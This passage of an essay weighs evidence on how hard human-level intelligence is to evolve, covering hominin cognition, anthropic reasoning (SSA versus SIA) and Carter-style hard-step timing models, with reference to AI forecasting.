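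Ornaments and markings bear more directly on symbolic thought. Neanderthals in Croatia collected eagle talons about 130,000 years ago, and cut marks and polish suggest that they wore them. Neanderthals also arranged broken stalagmites into rings in a French cave about 176,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* in Morocco were making shell beads at least 140,000 years ago, so the two groups left rather similar traces for a long time. Much earlier, someone in Java scratched a zigzag on a shell, probably between 430,000 and 540,000 years ago, when the only known humans there were *Homo erectus*. If the zigzag meant something and wasn't just a doodle, the capacity for symbols may be older than both Neanderthals and us.

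The most ambitious claim is that Neanderthals painted in three Spanish caves more than 64,000 years ago, some 20,000 years before *Homo sapiens* are known to have settled there. The date comes from mineral crusts over the paint. Critics say water can wash uranium out of such crusts and make them seem older than they are. The markings are lines, dots and a hand stencil, and no picture is universally accepted as the work of a Neanderthal.

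### Two species with small brains

If large brains were needed for this behaviour, hominins with small ones should not show it. *Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star caves in South Africa, lived between about 241,000 and 335,000 years ago and had a brain of only 465 to 610 millilitres. Yet *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) describes folds resembling ours in a region of the frontal lobes that we use for speech and toolmaking.

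More controversially, *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* (Berger, Makhubela and colleagues, 2025) argues that the species buried its dead. Some bones were still in their natural positions with sediment around them, so something had covered the bodies before the flesh decayed. The team ruled out sediment sliding over the bodies because of the shape of the cave and the layers around the bones. Hawks is an author of both papers, so neither is independent support for the other.

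The reviews that *eLife* published alongside the paper disagree. One reviewer had rejected the claim in 2023 because the team had not reconstructed how the bodies decayed and how their joints came apart. The revised analysis persuaded this reviewer that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead repeatedly. Another reviewer wanted an independent team to study the site and still objected that Berger and colleagues had said too little about other ways into the cave. Earlier work by some of the same team suggested that *Homo naledi* could have entered through an opening in the roof, walked down a passage and climbed a five-metre ledge, which is much easier than today's route. An easier entrance would make it less remarkable that bodies reached the chamber, but wouldn't explain why sediment covered them so quickly.

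Claims that *Homo naledi* used fire in the cave and engraved its walls are weaker. ScienceAlert reports that critics questioned the dating of the charcoal and whether people had made the engravings. Members of the excavation team acknowledge in *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* that no one has yet published dates for the fires, so later visitors might have lit them.

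In June 2026, researchers reported testing 23 *Homo naledi* teeth from at least 20 individuals for a protein that the Y chromosome produces, and they found it in none, according to Xinhua's *South African study finds no male markers in ancient human fossils* (2026). If half the population was male, the chance of drawing 20 females at random is about one in a million. Wits University's *Protein analysis of Homo naledi fossils finds zero male markers* (2026) presents this as a hint of a burial site for one sex. But the same result could come from a group of females that sheltered and died together, or from a population whose males had lost the marker gene, although the researchers consider that loss unlikely. Related males would share such a loss because fathers pass the Y chromosome to sons, so the one-in-a-million figure would not apply in that case.

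If the burials are real, a brain a third the size of ours was enough for a practice that many archaeologists had attributed only to us and Neanderthals. This might mean that human-like minds are older than large brains, or that burial requires less intelligence than archaeologists assumed. Elephants sometimes cover their dead with branches and earth, and few people take this as a sign of human-level intelligence.

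*Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 millilitres. Its discoverers thought it had hunted *Stegodon*, a small relative of elephants, and cooked with fire. In *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities*, Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026) tested the hunting claim by feeding a goat to a Komodo dragon at Zoo Atlanta and comparing the tooth marks with marks on 3,155 *Stegodon* bones. Dragon bites were mostly on the meatiest parts and stone-tool cuts were mostly on parts with little meat, so the small humans were probably scavenging what the dragons left.

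The evidence for fire was even poorer. About a fifth of the 2,430 rodent bones from layers left by *Homo sapiens* were burnt, compared with none of the 4,240 from the older *Homo floresiensis* layers. So *Homo floresiensis* is no longer a striking example of advanced behaviour in a small-brained hominin. Its ancestors probably reached Flores more than a million years ago, and the lineage seems to have made stone tools there from then on without mastering fire. Having tools and free hands therefore did not always lead to runaway brain growth.

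*Heterochronies and allometries in the evolution of the hominid cranium* favours the view that *Homo naledi* descended from *Homo erectus* and shrank, while *Homo floresiensis* descended from an ancestor that already had a small brain. If so, brain size fell in the lineage leading to *H. naledi* and never grew much in the one leading to *H. floresiensis*, though both classifications are uncertain.

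### Whether *Homo sapiens* had something more

Figurative art is the best archaeological evidence for a real difference. A cave painting of a pig with human-like figures on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi is at least 51,200 years old, and by about 40,000 years ago people in Germany were carving animals from mammoth ivory. No comparable picture or carving is securely linked to any hominin other than *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals in Europe also made broadly similar stone tools for more than 200,000 years, while the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them adopted new styles every few thousand years.

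Early *Homo sapiens* also left no known figurative art, for most of our species' roughly 300,000-year history. In the Levant about 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals were making very similar tools. Either an important change in the brain happened late, within our species, or people with modern brains went for a very long time without making pictures that survived. If the second explanation is true of our ancestors, it could also be true of Neanderthals.

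Geneticists have found a few candidates for a biological difference. Nearly all living people have a version of the gene *TKTL1* whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by one amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues put both versions into the brains of mouse and ferret embryos. The modern version increased the number of a type of cell that produces cortical neurons, but the Neanderthal version did not. Clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory also produced fewer of these cells with the Neanderthal version. Pinson's team inferred that modern humans make more neurons in the frontal part of the cortex.

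Roberto Herai and colleagues replied in 2023 that some living people carry the older version of *TKTL1*, and nobody has shown that they think differently. The experiments also stopped long before adulthood, and other genes might have compensated in a Neanderthal. *TKTL1* could plausibly explain a difference in how brains develop, but it is not yet evidence of a difference in intelligence.

Other researchers explain the pace of innovation by how many people there were and how much contact they had. Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that most learners copy a difficult skill slightly worse than their teacher, while a lucky few improve on it. If one learner in 100 surpasses the teacher, a group of 20 learners has an 18% chance of producing at least one who does, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. Large, connected populations can therefore accumulate techniques that small ones lose. In 2009 Adam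 Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas estimated that sophisticated tools and art became common in Europe at about the same population density at which they first appeared in Africa.

Neanderthals fit this account well, since their genomes point to small, isolated populations. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings. But studies of recent hunter-gatherers often find that the complexity of their tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on their numbers. Krist Vaesen and colleagues also argued in 2016 that the population models rely on doubtful assumptions about how people learn. And a better mind could have been what allowed *Homo sapiens* to support larger populations and trade over longer distances. Population size could explain the archaeological record without a difference in intelligence, but it doesn't rule one out.

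### What each history implies about difficulty

| History | Separate origins | Where the main difficulty could lie |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from a common ancestor | One, at least 750,000 years ago | Before that ancestor, or in building up culture afterwards |
| Gained in parallel | Two or three | Before the common ancestor |
| Unique to *Homo sapiens* | One, within roughly the last 750,000 years | Anywhere, including the last step |

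If several kinds of human inherited their intelligence from a common ancestor, it evolved only once among them, but they would have had the intelligence needed for farming more than 700,000 years before anyone farmed. After the last ice age, farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years. That would suggest that the long delay had more to do with climate, population and accumulated knowledge than with the need for another rare mutation.

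If the capacity arose in parallel, we can roughly estimate how quickly. The lineage leading to Neanderthals and Denisovans existed for about 150,000 years before it split, and each branch then lasted about 550,000 more, for a total of 1.25 million lineage-years. Archaeologists know very little about Denisovan behaviour, so it is safer to count only the Neanderthals as a success. One success in 1.25 million lineage-years is at least 40 times the highest rate that seemed plausible for monkeys, crows and the other clever lineages. At that rate, the remaining steps would have been easy for a hominin that already had a fairly large brain and stone tools. But everything that produced that hominin happened only once, on our own line of descent, and could still have been extremely unlikely. The estimate also fails if Neanderthals owed part of their abilities to interbreeding.

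If only *Homo sapiens* ever had the capacity, the last step looks harder, but by less than one might expect. There were no successes in 1.25 million lineage-years. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is then 2.4 per million years, so the average wait could have been as short as 420,000 years. Adding about 1.6 million years for *Homo erectus* in Asia and a million for the ancestors of *Homo floresiensis* raises that minimum only to about 1.3 million years. *Homo sapiens* then spread across the territory of the remaining hominins and cut their time short. A wait of a million years is short on a planet that stays habitable for billions, but these failures are also compatible with a wait of many billions.

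The evidence best fits a mixture of the inherited and parallel accounts. Fire use, toolmaking and perhaps some use of symbols began early, and brains then grew on several branches that kept exchanging genes. A late change unique to *Homo sapiens* is still possible, but the archaeological signs of it appear so long after our species began that they are poor evidence of when, or whether, our brains changed.

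## Correcting for the fact that we are here to ask

All our evidence about animal minds comes from a planet where people evolved. This creates an *observation selection effect*, a bias from having evidence only from places with observers. A telephone poll about telephone ownership has the same flaw, because everyone who answers has a telephone, whether ownership is common or rare.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two extremes. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, most planets with life reach human-level intelligence, because there are many simple ways to build an intelligent brain and evolution can get there by small steps. Under *Hard Intelligence*, only one in 10^1000 does, because workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. If Hard Intelligence is true, Earth's history greatly understates how much searching evolution needed. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*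 raises this as a problem for AI forecasts based on that history.

We need a rule for reasoning from our own existence before deciding what, if anything, we can learn from the fact that intelligence evolved in our past.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. How likely is heads? You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads now?

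The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your *reference class*, the set of observers you count yourself among. Here that could be everyone in a room. Before you learn your number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in the class wakes up in a room either way. Once you learn it, the odds change. All the people created after heads are in the first ten rooms, compared with only 1% of those created after tails. By Bayes' rule:

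P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, which brings the odds back to even.

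| Rule | Chance of heads before learning the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

SSA and SIA differ on whether your existence is evidence about the coin. Under SSA, someone would have woken up in a room however the coin landed, so waking up is not evidence either way. Under SIA, you might never have existed, and a thousand rooms gave you more chances to exist than ten, so waking up is evidence that there are a thousand.

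### Applying the rules to planets

Suppose we use SSA with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class. On both hypotheses, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Our existence therefore has a probability of 1 either way and should not change our odds.

This result depends on the reference class. If the class included every animal with a brain, Hard Intelligence would make it extremely unlikely that a random member belonged to a civilization, and our existence would be strong evidence against that hypothesis. Leaving out animals that can't ask the question seems reasonable, but philosophers don't agree on how to decide what belongs in the class.

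SSA's neutrality also requires a universe so large that someone would evolve somewhere even if Hard Intelligence were true. The part we can observe has about 10^22 stars. If there were no others, and each had one planet with life, Hard Intelligence would give only about one chance in 10^978 that anyone evolved. Our existence would then all but rule it out under either rule. The universe may well be large enough. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, judge that most cosmologists probably think it is infinite.

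SIA, by contrast, strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence. In a universe of a given size, Non-hard Intelligence produces roughly 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as Hard Intelligence does, so SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard over Hard Intelligence by that factor. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if all our other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

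### Why the octopus is better evidence than we are

Without SIA, we have to rely on traits that observers could exist without, such as sonar. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure, by the same arithmetic as learning the room number.

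Our existence did not depend on most of the traits that evolved outside our own line of descent, but it did depend on some. The bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen were not our ancestors, but large animals could not have evolved without them. Any observers who breathe oxygen will find that something on their planet produced it, however unlikely that was. Octopus intelligence is much better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, since nothing in human evolution seems to have depended on it.

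Suppose an octopus-grade mind also evolves separately on a planet with observers with probability 0.9 if such minds are easy to evolve and 0.01 if they are hard. The human step has probability 1 on both hypotheses, because we are considering only planets where it happened, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Seeing an octopus therefore multiplies the odds that such minds are easy to evolve by 0.9/0.01, or 90. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 99% confident that they are easy, someone who started at 1% should be about 48% confident, and someone who started at one in a million should rise only to about one in 11,000. As Shulman says of SSA in his slides, such evidence should change our minds, but the answer still depends on where we started.

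Six of the seven clever lineages outside the apes are vertebrates, so they aren't independent of each other. Multiplying by 90 for each of the seven, to get odds of about 48 trillion to one, would therefore be a mistake.

We may learn little about human-level minds even from a strong result about octopus-level ones. To see why, suppose there is at most one hard step between the first animals and us, and we initially give four possibilities equal odds.

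| Where the hard step is | Chance of a separate octopus-grade mind | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9 | 25% | 33% |
| In producing the wormlike ancestor's nervous system | 0.9 | 25% | 33% |
| Between that ancestor and complex cognition | 0.01 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Between complex cognition and humans | 0.9 | 25% | 33% |

The octopus almost eliminates one possibility, but the probability of a hard step somewhere falls only from 75% to 67%. It falls further, from 90% to 68%, for someone who gave that possibility 70% and each of the others 10%. Our confidence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our confidence in each way it could be hard, so ruling out one of them should lower the total. Shulman and Bostrom defend convergence as evidence on this basis.

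### What convergence leaves hidden

A hard step in the ancestor's nervous system might leave no visible trace. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that early nervous systems could differ in how far later evolution can extend them, and that the first kind to appear might take the niches that others would need. If nearly every planet with animals soon evolved some kind of nervous system, but only one kind in a million could lead to a human brain, then only one such planet in a million could produce observers. On that planet, octopuses and crows would have inherited the good design too, and biologists would see clever animals in many lineages, just as we do. This would be deep homology, as with eyes, but in a component no one has identified.

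Earth might also be unusually favourable. Shulman and Bostrom mention its geology, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics. If only one living planet in a billion has a climate steady enough for large brains, octopuses and humans both needed that climate, so we can't learn how rare it is from the fact that both evolved. That rarity matters to an astronomer estimating the number of civilizations, but less to an engineer building AI. Shulman and Bostrom think a lack of meteor impacts probably doesn't correspond to any difficult problem in designing AI, but find it somewhat more plausible that early neurons do.

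Two animals can also behave in similarly clever ways with very different brains. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a chess program that beats every human but can't easily be adapted to anything else. An octopus might likewise have a kind of brain that works well up to its present level but can't evolve much beyond it. If so, the ease of evolving octopuses is little evidence that humans were easy to evolve.

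Comparing octopuses and crows to chess programs is rather harsh, since these animals solve many kinds of problem. The objection that such abilities may not lead to human-level intelligence hardly applies to monkeys, because their brains are built very much like ours, and at least one lineage with that kind of brain reached human level. But monkeys also share most of whatever luck our ancestors had, so they are the least independent evidence. Octopuses are the most independent evidence we have, but the least certain to be relevant.

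The last step, from clever animals to humans, has no second example outside the hominins, and pre-emption could explain that even if the step is easy. Shulman and Bostrom say that estimating its rate would therefore need the kind of correction researchers have applied to past disasters. Suppose humans could evolve only after ten million years without a major asteroid impact. We would then find such a gap in our past however often asteroids hit planets like ours, so the gap could make impacts look rarer than they are.

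Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* disputes this correction, arguing that the effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. That debate matters less for the last step than the comparison suggests. If pre-emption always happens, the absence of rivals is equally likely whether the step is easy or hard, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning we should ignore it even without the correction.

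### The case for SIA and its price

SIA would make most of these difficulties unimportant, because its support for the view that intelligence evolves easily is far stronger than any evidence from animals. Philosophers also have independent reasons to like it, including that it blocks the *Doomsday argument*, which seems to show that humanity will probably die out sooner than we think.

In Bostrom and Ćirković's example, you are roughly the 70 billionth human to be born. If there will be 200 billion humans in total, a randomly chosen human has one chance in 200 billion of having your place in the sequence. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is 1,000 times smaller. Under SSA, your place therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

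Bostrom and Ćirković reject both the Doomsday argument and SIA. They say the Doomsday argument relies on assumptions about the reference class that we are free to refuse. Their main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

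Ken Olum, who defends SIA, replied that perhaps we should start out doubting theories in proportion to the size of the universe they describe. That would cancel the extra weight SIA gives to the larger universe. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not theories that describe less matter. They also change the story so that the universe is the same size on both theories and only the density of observers differs, so doubting large universes would no longer cancel the extra weight.

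In this version, the philosopher bets on the theory with more observers and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but the philosopher initially favored the theory with more observers by a trillion to one. The philosopher therefore still favors it by about a million to one after the experiment, and bets on it again.

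The second story closely matches the choice between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, which also differ in how densely observers fill the same universe. Here the numbers are far more extreme. A believer in SIA who starts at 10^1000 to one in favour of Non-hard Intelligence would need about 167 independent experiments of that quality, all favouring Hard Intelligence, to return to even odds. It is hard to believe that anyone should be that confident in Non-hard Intelligence before studying any biology.

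Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, defends the presumptuous philosopher. He agrees that the philosopher's conclusion looks bad, but argues that adopting SSA to avoid it leads to worse conclusions, partly because SSA's results depend so much on an arbitrary reference class. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects SIA and keeps SSA, but it doesn't help much against someone who suspects that both rules are wrong.

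Infinite worlds cause a further problem. If we give any probability above zero to a universe containing infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes us certain that we live in one. But in an infinite universe, even Hard Intelligence can produce infinitely many observers like us. SIA was supposed to favour Non-hard Intelligence because it produces more of these observers, but if both hypotheses produce infinitely many, the ratio between them is undefined. Carlsmith concedes that this is a serious weakness, though similar problems affect other theories that add things up, including expected utility theory. We could avoid the problem by comparing the hypotheses within a very large but finite region, which restores the factor of 10^1000 and seems a natural choice, although SIA doesn't require it.

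### Finnveden's estimate

Our civilization took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no sign of others in space. SIA favours hypotheses under which more observers would see the same, so it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilizations would arise as late as ours. If it were common and often spread through space, someone else would probably have reached Earth first. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but they didn't calculate how rare.

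In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) estimated the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilization able and willing to spread between galaxies, starting from very wide uncertainty about how often life arises. The middle estimate at this stage was once per 10^100 planets. Finnveden then calculated that civilizations from about 1.74 × 10^16 planets would have had time to reach our galaxy by now if they travelled at 80% of the speed of light.

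The empty sky suggests that expanding civilizations are not very common, since otherwise one should already be here. But SIA counts against the explanation that life or intelligence is rare, because there would then be fewer observers like us. The table shows both effects, with the number of observers set to 1 in the third row.

| Fraction of planets producing an expanding civilization | Expected arrivals by now | Chance of no arrivals | Relative number of observers | Weight (chance × observers) |
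|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 17.4 | 0.00000003 | 100 | 0.000003 |
| 10^-16 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10^-17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 10^-18 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the probability lies between 10^-17 and 10^-16. At Finnveden's median of 3.9 × 10^-17, our galaxy would have had about an even chance of remaining unvisited.

This refines the 2012 paper. If, as Finnveden assumed, at least one civilization in 10,000 spreads between galaxies, SIA and the empty sky together rule out both of Shulman and Bostrom's hypotheses. Hard Intelligence implies far too few observers, while under Non-hard Intelligence over a trillion civilizations would have come our way. The median estimate lies between them, with intelligence evolving on fewer than one Earth-like planet in a trillion. That is vastly more often than one in 10^1000, but too rarely to count as easy in the ordinary sense.

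The conclusion changes if civilizations hardly ever leave home. The empty sky then no longer limits how common they are, and SIA pushes the chances of life and intelligence on each planet back towards 1. Commenting on the post, Shulman thought the general range was plausible to within a few orders of magnitude but was less sure of the specific figures. Finnveden agreed that the exact distribution deserved little confidence.

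Finnveden also separates what we should believe from how we should act, which the 2012 paper doesn't do. Finnveden favours *Anthropic Decision Theory*, on which our existence doesn't make it more likely that civilizations are common. But if they are common, many others in our position will reason as we do and make the same choice, so the choice has larger total effects. Someone who wants to do the most good overall should therefore act as if SIA were true. This gives a biologist no new reason to believe that intelligence evolves easily.

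Another reader of the post pointed out that SIA favours theories on which *we* are common, whether or not other kinds of life are. For example, it favours a theory on which only Earth has life, but is certain to have it, by two to one over a theory on which every planet has a 50% chance, because the first makes life on Earth twice as likely. The first theory is strange even before SIA is applied, and Finnveden's calculation avoids the problem by assuming that our route to civilization is no more special than any other. If that assumption is wrong, SIA could support the view that our route was easy without making other routes to intelligence seem any easier.

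## What the timing of evolution says about hard steps

Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it evolved, but it need not have taken as long as it did on Earth. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The Sun is slowly brightening, and most models predict that heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will kill plants and animals in about a billion years. Intelligence therefore evolved after about four-fifths of the available time had passed. In 1983 Brandon Carter argued that we should expect intelligence to evolve this late if it is extremely unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

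### Carter's argument

Carter compared the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers with the time a star like the Sun allows. If evolution typically needed much less time, say 100 million years, we should have appeared when the Earth was young, and Carter could think of no reason for such a long delay. It would be a strange coincidence if the two times were about equal, because one depends on biology and the other on how fast the Sun burns its hydrogen. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than the Sun allows.

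On this view, time runs out on most planets like Earth before intelligence evolves. On the few where it evolves through luck, it rarely does so in the first tenth of the time available. Most observers will therefore look back on a history about as long as their star's lifetime, so the coincidence needs no further explanation.

### Picking locks against the clock

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) illustrates the statistics with an example in which someone has one hour to open five combination locks, in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial, the second has two, and so on up to five. Each dial has ten numbers, so each lock is ten times harder than the one before.

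| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

All five locks open in time in only about one attempt in 10,000. In the successful attempts, the two hardest locks take equally long on average, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. If evolution works like this, a long gap before an event suggests that the event was hard, but we can't tell from the gap whether it would usually take ten billion years or ten trillion.

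### How many hard steps fit Earth's history

Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time. The chance that it has happened by time *t* is about λ*t*. For two steps that must happen in order, the chance is about λ₁λ₂*t*²/2, because both must happen by time *t*, and they come in the right order only half the time. For *n* steps, the chance is about the product of the λs times *t*^*n*/*n*!, so it grows in proportion to *t*^*n*.

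Among planets where all *n* steps happen within the habitable time *T*, the λs cancel out, and the share that have finished by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. The average finishing time is *nT*/(*n* + 1), which leaves an average of *T*/(*n* + 1) before the planet stops being habitable. Throwing *n* darts at random at a line of length *T* gives the same answer, because the darts divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length.

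For Earth, we can take *T* to be about 5.6 billion years, with 1.1 billion left.

| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |

Four steps give an expected remainder closest to the actual one, but many other numbers of steps are compatible with it. With seven steps, the chance of finishing at least as early as we did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or 21.6%. With only one step, the chance of finishing at least as late as we did is about 20%. The formula is also based on the assumption that there were some hard steps, so a good fit doesn't show that there were any.

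Carter first favoured one or two hard steps, because astronomers then expected the Sun to keep Earth habitable for about another 5 billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, reduced this to about 1 billion years and raised the number of steps to five, or six if life began on Mars. The six were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. Hanson had estimated seven to nine steps, spaced about 300 million years apart, and predicted that Earth would probably stay habitable for only about another 300 million years. Later climate models predict at least twice that long, which is some evidence against steps that close together.

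The main candidates for hard steps are more evenly spaced than the model predicts, although some of its supporters also cite their even spacing as evidence for it. Mills and colleagues looked at five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and humans. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and individual gaps should vary a lot. If five darts landed at random on a line representing 5.6 billion years, all six gaps would be at least half a billion years long only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the people who draw up these lists prefer milestones that are well spread out, and treat two big changes close together as parts of the same one.

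### Estimating how long each step takes

Carter and Hanson assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose the transitions first and estimated how hard they were. They considered up to four transitions. In their main example, life originated 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence with language roughly now. They assumed in this example that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years.

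They first treated the average wait for each transition as almost completely unknown. It could be anything from about five minutes, roughly the time a very fast bacterium might take to double, to 10^19 years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then calculated how well different waits predicted the dates, counting only planets where every transition happens in time.

Short average waits fit the dates badly, because a transition that takes 100 million years on average will almost never take two billion. Long average waits fit much better, and beyond a certain point making them longer doesn't change the fit, just as the 10-hour and 100-hour locks took the same time to open. The dates can therefore rule out very fast transitions but not very slow ones. Ignoring the deadline would lead to the opposite conclusion, that all the transitions would almost certainly happen within 100 billion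 years.

The table shows how much probability remains, after taking the dates into account, for different chances of intelligence evolving on Earth in time.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1% | Chance above one in 10^12 | Chance above one in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Also cells with nuclei | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| Also sexual reproduction | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

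These figures depend heavily on the longest wait allowed at the start. With three transitions, lowering that limit from 10^19 years to 40 billion would give a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving in time. Lowering it to about 6 billion would raise that probability to 50%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unrealistically low. They point out that a chain of 300 amino acids could fold in more than 10^285 ways, so finding a particular one by blind search might take almost forever.

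That worry is reasonable for the origin of life, which had to begin without natural selection. It is less convincing for intelligence, because selection can favour each small improvement. They suggest that language might have needed a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless on their own, but they acknowledge that other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did.

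Several discoveries would change their conclusion. A second, independent origin of life or of complex cells would show that the step wasn't astronomically hard. Evidence that life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would show the same for the origin of life. But finding complex cells 3 billion years old wouldn't rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years for them to evolve. The conclusion would also change if Earth will stay habitable far longer than climate models suggest, or if biologists found easy routes through the transitions. Accepting the Self-Indication Assumption would overturn it too.

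Small red dwarfs can shine for a trillion years, about 200 times Earth's habitable span. If intelligence requires two hard steps, the model implies that a planet habitable for that long would have about 200², or 40,000, times Earth's chance of producing it. We should then expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf, unless planets around red dwarfs are much less suitable for life, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict.

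### New arguments about the first step

Recent replies to Carter have mostly concerned the origin of life. In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) accepts Carter's premise that the time life typically takes to begin is unrelated to the Sun's lifetime, and so is probably either much shorter or much longer. But Whitmire rejects the claim that our existence can't help us choose between these two possibilities, and argues that we should compare how probable life on Earth would be under each, even though we already know that life exists. Starting from even odds, Whitmire gets a probability above 91% that life typically begins quickly.

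*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) endorses this objection. The objection would be sound if someone had chosen Earth in advance and then checked it for life. But we are considering Earth because we live here, so the objection needs something like the Self-Indication Assumption. It also applies poorly to intelligence, because if intelligence typically evolved in much less time than the Sun allows, we would have to explain why it took 4.5 billion years here.

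*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) avoids this problem by using the date at which life began. It gives a formula for how strongly an early start favours a fast origin of life over a slow one, allowing for the time intelligence then needed to evolve. If life had appeared by 3.7 billion years ago, the age of the oldest fossils the paper accepts, the odds favour a fast origin by about 4 to 1. If it had appeared by 4.2 billion years ago, as a 2024 genetic study estimated, the odds rise to about 13 to 1. This is decent evidence that the origin of life was not a hard step, but the later steps could still be hard.

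### Waiting for oxygen

Geologists have suggested that a lack of oxygen could have delayed intelligence on Earth even if it evolves easily. Carter couldn't think of anything that would have caused such a delay. Mills and colleagues point out that for most of Earth's history the air held too little oxygen for people to live. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level. Fires need about 88% to burn in the open, so an industrial civilization would need more oxygen than its people do. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed.

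The first complex cells needed far less oxygen than humans do, but they probably still couldn't have evolved before oxygen began to build up in the air about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago. Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Each transition could have happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and humans could have evolved when we did because Earth only became suitable for us late in its history.

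Mills and colleagues suggest that these transitions seem to have happened only once because of pre-emption and lost lineages. Photosynthesis is an example of pre-emption. Bacteria evolved two separate ways of getting energy from light, one using chlorophyll and the other using retinal, a relative of vitamin A. A modelling study they cite found that the two systems suit opposite conditions, so neither can take over completely. Any newcomer would have to compete with a well-adapted rival of its own kind. Similarly, life may have started only once because its descendants filled the air with oxygen, destroying the conditions in which it began.

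The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations tend to be older than repeated ones, as we'd expect if evidence of other lineages that evolved them is lost over time. He also found that most groups that had independently evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some predatory snails use, contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear.

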